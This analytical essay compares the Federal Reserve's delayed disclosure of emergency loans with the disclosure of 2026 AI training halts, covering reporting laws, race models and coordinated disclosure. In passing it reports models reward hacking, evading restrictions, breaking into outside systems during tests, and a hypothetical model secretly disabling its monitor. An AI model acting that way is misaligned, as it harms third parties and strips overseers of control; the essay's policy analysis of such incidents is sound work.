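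Some banks disclose that they have placed collateral with the Federal Reserve in case they later need to borrow. In *Where Collateral Sleeps*, Gorton, Ross and Ross (2024) searched banks' annual filings with the securities regulator and found that an average of 14 per cent had disclosed this since 1995, with more doing so in recent years. Many of these banks combined this collateral in one figure with collateral placed at the Federal Home Loan Banks, which carries no stigma.

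Share prices reacted badly when banks began to make this disclosure, although having collateral in place makes a bank safer and does not mean it has borrowed. The banks that disclosed it tended to be the riskier ones. Gorton and colleagues argue that a risky bank gains more by showing it is ready for a run than it loses through stigma, while a safe bank has no need to disclose. Investors may therefore have been reacting to the kind of bank that makes the disclosure. If every bank had to publish the same figure, investors could infer much less from it about any one bank.

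### How long the secret lasts for large and small banks

For a large regional bank, the real delay can be as short as a day. The district figures are published on Thursdays and record only the position on Wednesdays, as the St. Louis Fed's FRED series *Assets* for San Francisco shows. A loan taken on a Wednesday therefore appears the next day. A loan taken on a Thursday appears a week later if the bank still owes the money the following Wednesday. A bank that repays by Tuesday stays out of the figures, but a bank in a run can seldom repay so soon.

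A few days of secrecy can still be useful. Kelly doubts that the discount window can rescue a bank the market has given up on, but he thinks it might keep such a bank open until the weekend, when the authorities have time to arrange something better. A bank that borrows on a Thursday has a good chance of reaching the weekend before the figures come out.

Large banks seem to take the risk of exposure seriously. Gorton and colleagues used confidential data to show that, among big banks, those with a larger share of their district's assets placed less collateral with the Federal Reserve. Investors could identify these banks most easily if they borrowed. The banks might have other reasons for placing less collateral, but if they do so for fear of being identified, the weekly report discourages them from preparing even in years when nobody borrows, which makes a later crisis more dangerous.

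A small bank can usually expect to stay hidden for the full two years. Its overnight loan of a few million dollars is too small to pick out from the billions in the district figures, and there may be hundreds of other banks in the district that could have taken it. Yet Armantier and colleagues found stigma especially among smaller banks between 2014 and 2024. The weekly report is therefore unlikely to be the main reason that small banks avoid the window. They may overestimate the chance of discovery, or they may worry about their supervisors' opinion or the eventual publication of their names. If the Federal Reserve merged more of its district figures, large banks would stay hidden for more of the delay that Congress intended, but small banks would gain little because they already stay hidden for nearly all of it.

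## How halts at AI developers have become public

The Federal Reserve has a same-day record of every discount window loan it makes, and a statute sets when the public learns of each one. No public body keeps a similar record of AI halts. Most of what outsiders know about the halts of 2026 comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, the Californian companies that make the ChatGPT and Claude assistants. With one exception, the companies halted their own work and then chose when to disclose it.

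### What counts as a halt

An AI halt is a stop to training, testing or release because of a danger, so postponing a model for lack of computer chips is not a halt. A halt may be partial or temporary, and it may come before the work begins, as when a developer delays a training run. Withdrawing a model from a company's own staff also counts, because giving it to them is a limited release.

Reporting laws mostly concern incidents, such as a model breaking into a computer it had no permission to enter, rather than decisions to halt. Most of the halts of 2026 followed incidents, but either can occur without the other.

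Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes two decisions from earlier that year that are hard to classify as halts. In February the company discarded three days of training on its model Mythos Preview, because the model had begun to earn rewards by cheating, and resumed from an earlier copy. In April it began a freeze of about a month on changes to the tasks it uses for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives a score for the results. Neither decision clearly stopped training, so the table below leaves both out. But Anthropic published this account on 31 August, at least 123 days after the freeze began, which is longer than the known wait for any halt in the table.

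OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's new alarm system. Staff who receive the most serious kind of alarm about a model are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Even a very small pause of this kind would fit the definition of a halt. If alarms are common, a duty to report every halt would make the important ones hard to find among the trivial ones.

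### A halt ordered by the government

The exception began at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, when Anthropic received a letter signed by the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. The Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release* reports that the letter required the company to block all foreign nationals from using two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic employees.

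Anthropic shut off both models for everyone that evening to be sure of complying, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). In *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, Kahn (2026) attributes the order to national security export controls, which normally restrict what companies may sell or send abroad. So the government chose to stop foreigners' access, and Anthropic extended the halt to its other customers. By 31 August, Anthropic was again writing about customers who used Fable 5.

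The public learned of this halt on the day it happened, since customers notice when a product they use disappears. People outside a company can't see that it has stopped a training run. The reasons for the halt were less clear. The law firm Greenberg Traurig notes that Anthropic understood the government to be worried about a way around Fable 5's safeguards, but Anthropic said it had received no detailed written support for that view.

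### Ten halts and their dates

The table lists the main halts of 2026 in the order they became public. The third column shows who outside the developer, if anyone, heard about each halt privately beforehand.

| Halt | When it began | Outsiders told first | Published | Days from halt to publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 12 June | The government ordered it | 12 June | 0 |
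| OpenAI: staff use of a long-running model | No date given | None known | 20 July | Several weeks at least |
| Anthropic: all cybersecurity tests | 23 July | Test partner and affected organisations, 27 July | 30 July | 7 |
| OpenAI: some work on its model Astra | 6 or 7 August | One news outlet, 7 August | 7 August | 0 or 1 |
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning for models meant for release | Between about 21 July and 4 August | None known | 18 August | About 14 to 28 |
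| OpenAI: its largest planned reinforcement learning run | No date given | None known | 18 August | Unknown |
| Anthropic: riskier reinforcement learning tasks | After the incidents it found in July | None known | 31 August | At most about 39 |
| OpenAI: training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | 25 or 26 September | Federal agencies, about related incidents | By 26 September | 0 or 1 |
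| Anthropic: first stage of training for a new base model | No date given | None known | 26 October | More than a month |
| Anthropic: first stage of training for its latest model | November | None known | 30 November | 0 to 29 |

Outsiders can date the start of only four of the ten halts to within a day, so they cannot calculate exactly how long the public waited to learn of the other six. The Federal Reserve's quarterly files give the date of every loan. The table also leaves out any halt that the developer never mentioned, so it cannot show how common halts are or how long the typical one stays secret.

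### Halts announced after they ended

OpenAI disclosed a pause in staff use of one of its models on 20 July 2026, in a post titled *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*. The company had given some employees a model designed to work alone for very long periods, and withdrew it after finding that it sometimes evaded restrictions. It then built new tests and monitoring before letting staff use the model again. When the post appeared, staff had already had access again for "several weeks".

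In that post, OpenAI explained in some detail what had gone wrong and how it had responded, but it didn't give the dates of the pause or mention telling a public authority. By then, it could also report that it had seen no serious evasion since the model's return. A developer can always report that a problem is fixed if it waits until then to publish, but if it announces a halt while the halt is under way, it has to admit that the problem remains.

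OpenAI's training pause in the summer became public in a similar way. On 18 August the company announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models meant for release. The pause followed a July incident in which its models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Since the two weeks were over by 18 August, the pause must have begun by about 4 August. Journalists have had to guess at the exact dates. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, places the pause in July, while Nolan (2026) places it in August.

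In the same post, OpenAI disclosed that immediately after the incident it had also stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet tools on its research computers. It restored more limited access fairly quickly. OpenAI wrote of "great cost" but gave no figure. Fortune (2026) reports that outside experts estimated the computing cost of investigating the incident, excluding the pause itself, at $4 million to $15 million.

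### Halts announced while they lasted

OpenAI moved much faster over Astra. On the night of 6 August, it concluded that it could not rule out that the model had a "critical" ability to carry out cyberattacks, the highest level in its own safety rules. The next day it published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), which said it was pausing work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. It gave the news to one outlet first, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

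That post did not mention the two-week training pause, which was still running on 7 August or had ended in the previous few days. So in the same week, the company announced one halt within a day and kept quiet about another. It may have had good reasons, such as not yet knowing how long the training pause would last. But readers could not tell from its prompt announcement about Astra whether it had stopped other work.

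On 18 August OpenAI disclosed an ongoing halt to its largest planned reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported on 1 September that the run had restarted on 28 August and that the company was still holding back some smaller experiments. Outsiders could follow this halt from its announcement to its end, though not from its beginning.

The late September pause was the broadest of OpenAI's halts. KQED reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* that the company decided to pause only hours after disclosing that it was reviewing the behaviour of its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, on federal websites. OpenAI had warned the agencies involved. It promised to resume training only once it was confident of additional safeguards, and said it expected to pause again.

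News reports gave different causes for this halt. Condon connected it with the federal websites, while IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) attributed it to an agent that had got round internet restrictions during training. Both could be right, but people who read only one report would have had a different idea of the danger from those who read only the other, even though the halt was public within a day.

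### What Anthropic told whom

Anthropic's July halt has the clearest timeline. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the company began checking old test records on Thursday 23 July, found signs that its models had reached the internet, and stopped all cybersecurity tests the same day. By Friday it had identified three incidents in which a model had entered another organisation's systems. On Monday it notified its test partner and tried to notify the three organisations, but reached only two. It published its account on Thursday 30 July.

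The people who needed to protect themselves therefore heard three days before the public. In the published account, Anthropic named itself and its models but not the affected organisations, and it held back most of the test records to protect them. Readers could learn about the halt without identifying anyone whose systems might still be vulnerable.

A month later, in its 31 August post, Anthropic added that it had resumed external tests and had also paused its riskier reinforcement learning tasks for several weeks. It had described the stop to its tests after a week, but waited to describe the training pause until most of that training was running again.

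The public has sometimes waited longer to hear about incidents than about halts. On 18 June there was an incident involving OpenAI and an online portal of Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people. The government learned of it 84 days later, on 10 September. In that time OpenAI published four posts about its own pauses. The comparison is not entirely fair, because a company knows about a halt as soon as it decides on one but may discover an incident late. If OpenAI discovered this one only in September, the delay reflects its monitoring more than its openness.

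### What the law requires

Legislators have written reporting duties for AI developers, and the United States securities regulator's rule on cyber incidents can also apply to them. The table sets out four of these requirements.

| Law | What triggers the duty | Deadline | Who receives the report | What stays confidential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or an authority such as the police in the 24-hour cases | The report, which is exempt from public records requests |
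| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A safety incident, defined much as in California | 72 hours after the developer determines that it happened | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | Apparently much the same as in California |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | A serious incident involving one of the most powerful general-purpose models | "Without undue delay" in the Act, and 2 to 15 days in the code | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Trade secrets and other confidential information |
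| US securities rule on cyber incidents | A cyber incident that a listed company judges material to investors | Four business days after that judgement | The public | Technical details that would hamper the response |

California passed SB 53 in September 2025. It recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, or alters or steals them, and death or injury results;
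- a catastrophic risk comes to pass, which means a single event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage;
- developers lose control of a model and someone dies or is hurt;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

Most of these require serious harm to have happened already. The fourth does not, but it excludes behaviour that a test was designed to provoke. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly report that gives combined figures on incidents without naming the developers. The Federal Reserve disclosed its lending in a similar way before 2010.

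OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice. It gives a developer two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. The developer must then send updates until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

The securities rule, adopted in 2023, is the only one of the four with a formal procedure for delaying publication. A listed company must publish within four business days unless the Attorney General determines in writing that publication would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The Attorney General can delay the report by 30 days, then by another 30, and by a further 60 in extraordinary national security cases. After 120 days, the company needs special permission from the Securities and Exchange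 Commission. The company therefore cannot delay the report on its own authority, although it makes the first judgement about whether the incident is material.

### Whether anyone must report a halt

None of these laws requires a developer to report the halt itself. Suppose a developer stops a training run on 1 March because its model has secretly disabled a monitoring program during ordinary use. If the behaviour shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, California requires the developer to report it by 16 March. The developer must give the date, a short description and the reasons the event qualifies, but need not say that it stopped the run. If the same behaviour had appeared in a test designed to provoke it, the developer would not have to report anything, even if it then abandoned the model.

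The EU's AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents together with "possible corrective measures", which could include a halt. It also requires them to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the computing threshold for the strictest rules. But it does not require them to give notice when they stop training such a model before any serious incident. The Commission may therefore know about a large training run without learning that the developer has halted it.

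California's government could also learn of some halts privately. The largest developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. A pause like the one OpenAI disclosed on 20 July might well appear in such a summary, but the requirement doesn't cover the decisions developers make after assessing a risk.

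Under these laws, most of the halts in the table could have stayed secret indefinitely. Several of the incidents behind them might not have met California's definition, since a model can enter a stranger's computer without causing a death. The developers have proposed changes that would narrow this gap. Anthropic (2026) suggested counting the theft of a model's weights as a critical incident even if it causes no injury. OpenAI asked California to require developers to monitor models for potential serious incidents during training and testing. That would uncover more incidents, but it would not require developers to report decisions to stop.

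ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, wants independent evaluators to work inside AI companies with "employee-like access". This would give outsiders another way to learn of halts, possibly on the day the company decided on them, whether or not the public found out. Whether the evaluators could then tell a government would depend on the terms of the arrangement.

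### What investors are entitled to know

Anthropic had to disclose more to sell shares to the public than the AI laws required. Its filing for a share offering, made public on 26 October, revealed that the company had delayed the first stage of training for a new base model by more than a month while it strengthened protection against theft. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that the disclosure was in the section on risk factors, which ran to about 94 pages.

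American law requires such a filing to describe the main risks of buying the shares, and Anthropic warned that pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors. A company that gives this warning has a strong reason to disclose any pause that has already occurred. In a 2021 case about Google's parent company, Alphabet, the federal appeals court that covers California held that a company can mislead investors by describing a risk as merely possible when it has already come about.

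The timing also followed a rule. A company can first submit its filing to the regulator confidentially, but it generally has to make the filing public at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offering to investors. Anthropic's shares started trading on 19 November, 24 days after the public filing. When outsiders learned of the halt therefore depended on the timetable of the share sale, not on when the halt began or whether the danger had passed.

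The securities rule on cyber incidents applies once a company is listed, but it is a poor fit for AI. It covers unauthorised events that endanger the company's own systems or data, so it may not apply if a company's model breaks into somebody else's computer. A decision to stop training is clearly not a cyber incident. American law also does not require companies to publish every fact that investors would like to know. The Supreme Court confirmed in *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024) that silence alone does not break the main rule against misleading statements, although a half-truth can.

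A halt big enough to affect revenue should still appear in the next regular report, but that could be months away. Suppose a newly listed company whose financial year ends in December halted a major training run on 15 November, the day after its third-quarter report was due. Its next regular report would be the annual one, which a newly listed company must file within 90 days of the end of the year. The deadline would be 31 March, 136 days after the halt. Until then its managers could not lawfully trade on the news, but they would not have to announce it.

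In November, eleven days after the listing, Amodei announced in an essay that Anthropic was delaying the first stage of training for its latest model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company did not wait for a regular report to disclose the delay. Amodei said that no specific incident had prompted it, and that it would continue if safety work had not progressed enough by January. He called six weeks substantial because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

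He did not say when in November the delay began. If Anthropic had already decided on it by 19 November, people who bought shares that day did not know a halt was in progress, much as Lloyds shareholders did not know about HBOS's emergency loans when they voted to take it over. The buyers were better informed than those shareholders, because Anthropic had disclosed an earlier delay in the filing and warned of more.

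Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, to $106.45. We cannot tell how much of the rise was due to the halt, because the essay also covered regulation and the industry's pace, and newly listed shares are volatile. Still, the price would more likely have fallen if investors had seen the halt as a sign of hidden trouble, as a bank's creditors may see an emergency loan.

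## Whether delayed disclosure suits AI halts

Developers mostly decide for themselves when the public learns of a halt. A law could set the timing instead, and it could follow the American rule for central bank loans, under which the firm is named only after a year or two. Nobody seems to have proposed this for AI halts. Engineers have long published software flaws after a delay, and economists have modelled races in which rivals can or cannot see each other, but applying either to a halt takes some inference.

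### Dangers that nobody has fixed yet

A developer that explains why it stopped may help someone exploit the danger. Anthropic delayed a training run in 2026 to better protect its model weights from theft. A thief who heard about this on the first day would have learned that the protection was still inadequate and that there was reason to hurry. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) raises a similar worry that sharing safety research between hostile states could advance harmful capabilities or expose secrets. For example, people who study what AI cyberattacks could do to a country may need detailed knowledge of its digital infrastructure.

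Software engineers deal with this problem through coordinated disclosure. Someone who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately, and publishes once a fix is out or a deadline has passed. Project Zero, a Google team that hunts for flaws in widely used software, gives makers 90 days. If the maker produces a fix in time, the team normally waits another 30 days so that users can install it. If attackers are already using the flaw, the maker gets only seven days. The CERT Coordination Center, which handles reports about many companies' products, normally allows 45 days.

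The Federal Reserve's delay is the same length whether or not the bank has recovered. The delay before a software flaw is published can end sooner if the maker fixes the flaw faster, and the deadline gives the maker a reason to do so. The software approach seems better suited to a dangerous AI system, but it would be hard to apply. The person who finds a software flaw is often an outsider, who can set a deadline and publish if the maker does nothing. An AI developer usually discovers the danger itself, so nobody else knows that a disclosure is due. Some dangers also have no fix. If a training method reliably produces models that hide what they are doing, there is no update that everyone can install.

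Engineers have also found that they can publish the existence of a flaw long before its details. In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial in which it names the maker, the product and the deadline about a week after reporting a flaw, but withholds all technical details. Anthropic similarly announced in November 2026 that it was delaying a training run to protect its weights and improve alignment, which means making a model act as people intend. It also reported that it had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. None of this showed a thief where to find a weakness. The risk of helping attackers therefore justifies withholding technical details, but seldom justifies hiding the halt itself.

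### What rivals do when they know where they stand

News of a halt might also make competitors less careful. The theory behind this fear goes back to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. If its safety level is 0.7, its AI succeeds with probability 0.7 and otherwise causes a disaster.

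Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. When e is 1, losing the race is as bad for a team as a disaster. A large μ means that ability matters more than cutting corners.

Suppose two teams with an enmity of 1 know each other's capabilities, which are 1.2 and 0.9. The weaker team can overtake only by setting its safety at least 0.3 below the leader's. If the leader chooses 0.3, the weaker team could overtake only by taking no precautions, which would make disaster certain, so it gives up. If the leader chose 0.5, the weaker team could win with a safety level just below 0.2, and would prefer that to losing. The leader therefore chooses 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70 per cent. In general, the leader's safety level equals the gap in capability divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1, so the race is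 most dangerous when the teams know they are almost level.

The table shows the chance of disaster under three states of knowledge. The formulas are from Armstrong and colleagues, for n teams when μ is small, and the percentages are their results applied to two teams.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, small μ | e = 1, μ = 2 | e = 0.5, μ = 2 | e = 0.5, μ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 1 − μ/(en) | 0% | 0% | 60% |
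| Only its own | 1 − nμ/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)) | 33% | 19% | 82% |
| Everyone's | 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) | 42% | 23% | 73% |

Complete ignorance is always safest. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought real teams were close to it, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Developers in 2026 test their models constantly, so a disclosure rule can only move them between the last two rows. Public knowledge is the more dangerous of these in two of the examples and the less dangerous in the third, where enmity is moderate and cutting corners gives a large advantage.

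Later work suggests the same. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* models states that compete to use a dangerous military technology. It finds that revealing capabilities reduces competition between states that turn out to be far apart in capability, but gives those that turn out to be close more reason to take risks. *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that a trailing state will often hold back from using a risky technology until it catches up with the leader. If the leader halts, the trailing state can catch up sooner.

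None of these models includes a halt, but by their logic the effect of announcing one should depend on who has stopped. If the leader halts and the others know it, they may take more risks because they see a chance to catch up. If a developer that is already behind halts, the gap widens and the leader can be more careful.

Even if secrecy helps for this reason, it would not have to last long. A rival can exploit a six-week pause during those weeks and perhaps for a month or two afterwards. The leading American developers are only months apart, so news that a competitor paused two years ago would be almost useless to them. The race argument might justify a delay of weeks, but it does not justify the two years in the banking rule.

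### Whether a halt looks like failure

Banks refuse cheap loans because borrowing makes them look weak. A developer might likewise continue a dangerous training run, or avoid asking a government laboratory for help, if it expects that stopping or asking for help would make customers and investors think it has lost control of its model.

Suppose a halt would cost a developer $50 million in lost time and spare it a danger it values at $60 million. The developer should halt, but if publication would cost it another $20 million in reputation, it carries on. A delay that cut the reputational cost to $5 million would make the halt worthwhile again. The developer counts only its own losses, and the danger to everyone else may be far larger than $60 million, so even a small stigma could do great harm by deterring a halt.

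What developers did in 2026 shows little sign of this stigma. Anthropic's shares rose on the day it announced its November delay, and the company seemed keen to talk about it. Amodei (2026) explains why in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He writes that those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice once a few people have done this. He calls this a "Race to the Top", and it only works if other people hear what Anthropic has done.

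But the November delay was unusually easy to announce, because Amodei could say that no security incident had prompted it. Developers have been slower to admit incidents. Google's Gemini model broke into three companies in May during a test of its hacking abilities. The public heard about it on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal made enquiries, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, by the legal research institute LawAI, says that OpenAI did not report a separate May incident involving RubyGems, a software library service. LawAI thinks this may be partly because the European reporting duty is unclear, so embarrassment may not be the only reason.

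Developers may therefore be stigmatised more for the incident than for the halt that follows it. If so, they will publicise precautionary halts and keep quiet about those that would expose a failure. The publicised halts would then make halting look more respectable than it is, and nobody outside the companies could count the undisclosed ones.

Laboratory experiments on bank lending suggest a remedy other than secrecy. When randomly chosen banks had to borrow, borrowing revealed less about a bank, and more banks borrowed voluntarily. Routine pauses could have the same effect on AI developers, because outsiders would learn little from one developer's pause if every developer had to stop at the same points. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait after training any model that advances the frontier,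 before using it for research on making later models more capable. Amodei also wants the law to establish pauses of 60 to 90 days, according to UA.News' *Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks*. The benefit of routine pauses is inferred from the banking experiments, where the remedy worked only partly once the stigma had taken hold.

### Developers who need the warning now

The most important difference between news of an emergency loan and news of an AI halt seems to me to be who benefits when people act on it. A depositor who learns of a loan can protect only their own money, and harms the bank by doing so, while a developer that learns why a competitor stopped can check its own systems, which makes everyone safer.

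The order of announcements in the summer of 2026 suggests that one company's disclosure warned others and prompted them to look for incidents of their own. According to KTVU's dated account, OpenAI announced the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July. Two days later, Anthropic began a review of 141,000 test runs that found three incidents of its own. On 5 August, Meta reported that its Muse model had also entered another company's systems. The dates alone cannot prove that the first disclosure led to the others.

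The faults were similar too. Meta said that a "misconfiguration" in tests run by an outside firm had let Muse reach the internet. In its share-offering filing, Anthropic blamed an error in tests with an outside partner, which left its models connected even though it had asked for no web access. According to NDTV, some of the sessions lasted between 10 and 34 hours. If Google discovered its own May incident promptly, a warning in June could have led Meta and Anthropic to check their connections weeks earlier, though it could not have prevented the break-ins that had already happened.

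In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that every leading developer should act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it. No company could have followed this advice if OpenAI had kept the incident secret for two years. News of a halt adds to an incident report by showing that the developer thought the danger serious enough to give up time and money.

Supporters of delay can answer that a warning need not be public. A government agency could pass it to other developers in confidence, much as people who find a software flaw first tell the makers of the affected products. That would work for a danger that only a handful of companies could run into. It would work less well for a flaw in a common testing tool, because universities and small firms also use such tools, and a warning sent to hundreds of organisations would be unlikely to stay secret. Confidential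 warnings would also go to rivals who, in the race models, might take advantage of them.

### Restraint that others can see

A company may be willing to slow down only if its competitors do too. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two firms that care only about profit would slow down together without a government. In their model, each firm chooses a speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (a race), while safety research advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. Whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would end all their profits. Each firm's profit grows with its own capability at a rate α and shrinks with its rival's at a rate β.

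In Fudenberg and Koh's model, racing is the only stable outcome if the risk is low. If the risk is high enough, firms can keep pace with safety research, because each knows that the other would start racing if it saw a breach. Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that new capabilities stay hidden for a fixed lag L. A firm that starts racing can do so for that long before its rival notices and responds. A longer lag lets it build a larger lead, which makes racing more tempting.

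The calculation is short if the risk is a constant rate λ whenever capability is ahead of safety. Write r for the rate at which firms discount future profit, and let a = r − α + βg + λ and b = r − α + β + λ. A firm that keeps its word earns 1/(r − g(α − β)) for each dollar of current profit. A firm that secretly races earns

1/a − (1/a − 1/b) × e^(−aL).

Restraint lasts as long as the first amount is at least as large as the second. The table applies this condition to the invented values α = 0.6, β = 0.3, r = 0.4 and g = 0.5, with time in years.

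| Risk rate λ | Chance of disaster in a year spent ahead of safety | Longest lag at which restraint survives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 10% | None: the firms race |
| 0.16 | 15% | 3 months |
| 0.20 | 18% | 18 months |
| 0.25 | 22% | 3 years 10 months |
| 0.30 or more | 26% or more | Any lag |

With these numbers, a two-year delay would end firms' restraint at a risk rate of 0.20 but not at 0.25. Although the exact figures mean little, they show that secrecy does the most damage when the danger is moderate. If firms believe a race would probably destroy their business, they hold back even when they cannot see what their rivals are doing.

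Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing a rival's position can increase the danger, while Fudenberg and Koh found that hiding it can. Much of the difference comes from whether firms can respond to what they learn. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses its safety level once and cannot respond afterward. In Fudenberg and Koh's, firms watch each other for years and can punish a breach. Real developers are closer to the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model because they release several models a year, but unlike those firms, they disagree about how far safety research has got. Armstrong and colleagues also accepted, in a footnote, that secrecy can hinder trust and make agreements harder to reach.

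*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) offers some evidence about how people behave in such a race. Pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe development, which moved them one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Each unsafe choice paid more immediately but raised the player's own risk of a setback at the end, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. The game lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a one in five chance of being the last.

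Players were more likely to choose the unsafe option if their opponent had just done so, which raised the odds by more than 80 per cent in the fullest statistical models. They were also more likely to switch to the safe option if their opponent had chosen it. Players who had fallen behind took more risks than those who were ahead. A visible halt could therefore encourage a rival to be careful, but it could also leave the halted firm behind and tempt it to rush when it starts again.

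These findings deserve some caution. The two researchers had registered other hypotheses in advance, about the level of risk and players' attitudes to it, but the data did not support them. They found the effect of the opponent's choices afterwards. The experiment also did not test secrecy, because every player could see what the opponent had done.

Restraint requires proof that the other firm is still holding back. A company could announce a halt in March and quietly restart in April, so a rule would have to cover restarts as well. Somebody would also have to check, because a developer can announce a pause and carry on. Amodei would give that job to the evaluators he wants inside each company, whom he compares to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to let such evaluators in. But Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *On Dario’s Second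 Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies are not giving evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

Sharing technical findings can also be part of a bargain. *The IAEA Solution* models a pact in which the side that is behind gives up a dangerous technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Neither side could make such a trade if the law required it to keep its findings secret for a fixed period.

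### Orders that favour or punish a company

A government can misuse the power to order halts. The government's June order against Anthropic became public at once because customers lost access to two models. An order to stop a training run would have no such visible effect. If the law kept that order secret for two years, an official could stop one company and let its competitor continue with the same method.

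Disclosure after two years would also come far too late to repair the damage. If six weeks is a substantial delay in this industry, a company that loses two years has lost about 17 times as long. Banking has the same problem, since a bank wrongly refused a loan may fail before anyone learns of the refusal. But Congress at least limited favouritism in emergency lending by requiring facilities to be open to many borrowers, whereas an order to halt a model will usually concern one firm.

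This matters more if governments gain new powers. According to Mathur, Amodei's proposed law would let regulators block the training, internal use or sale of a model. Fudenberg and Koh cite critics who fear that government intervention would mainly protect the companies already in the lead. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all. He also points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive called for it to slow down.

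A halt order may still rest on intelligence that would be dangerous to publish. In that case, the issuer should immediately give the full record to someone who can act on it, such as a court or an auditor, and delay only public disclosure. American law gives a few legislators early access to the names of emergency borrowers, but no power to stop a loan.

AI halts raise the same difficulty over who decides what is too harmful to publish. When the appeals court rejected the program effectiveness test, it refused to let the Federal Reserve withhold whatever the Federal Reserve thought harmful to disclose. That reasoning seems to apply equally here. An agency that ordered a mistaken halt would be tempted to call the evidence sensitive, and a company that lost control of a model would be tempted to claim that disclosing its carelessness would create a security risk.

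An independent reviewer would reduce the problem without removing it. Few people understand these systems well enough to judge whether a description is dangerous, and many of them work for the developers or hope to. Mowshowitz raises a similar doubt when he asks who would decide whether the risk reports Amodei wants companies to publish are good enough. The Decoder describes a partial remedy proposed by Anthropic, in which evaluators would be rated and assigned so that a company could not choose a lenient one. A legislator could choose the reviewers of secrecy in the same way.

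### Where the comparison with banks breaks down

The main argument for hiding a borrowing bank's name is that publishing it can cause the failure depositors fear. AI developers face nothing quite like this. Customers and employees may leave after a halt, but they do not gain by leaving first, and their departure does not make the model more dangerous. Attackers could exploit the news in some cases, but that is a reason to withhold what would help them.

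Delay also makes disclosure safer less reliably for AI halts than for bank loans. After two years, most banks that borrowed have either recovered or failed, so disclosing their old loans can do little harm. A dangerous training method may become more dangerous in that time, because computing gets cheaper and more people can afford to try it. Mathur reports Amodei's view that Chinese models are generally six to twelve months behind American ones. A method that only one company could use when it halted might be within reach of many by the time a two-year delay expired, though defences may also have improved by then. Nobody can set the right date in advance, so technical details should be released only after a review of the danger, not automatically.

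By contrast, the bare fact of a halt loses its value to rivals within months. If Congress applied its two-year rule to halts, it would hide this harmless fact for far too long and might release the dangerous detail too soon.

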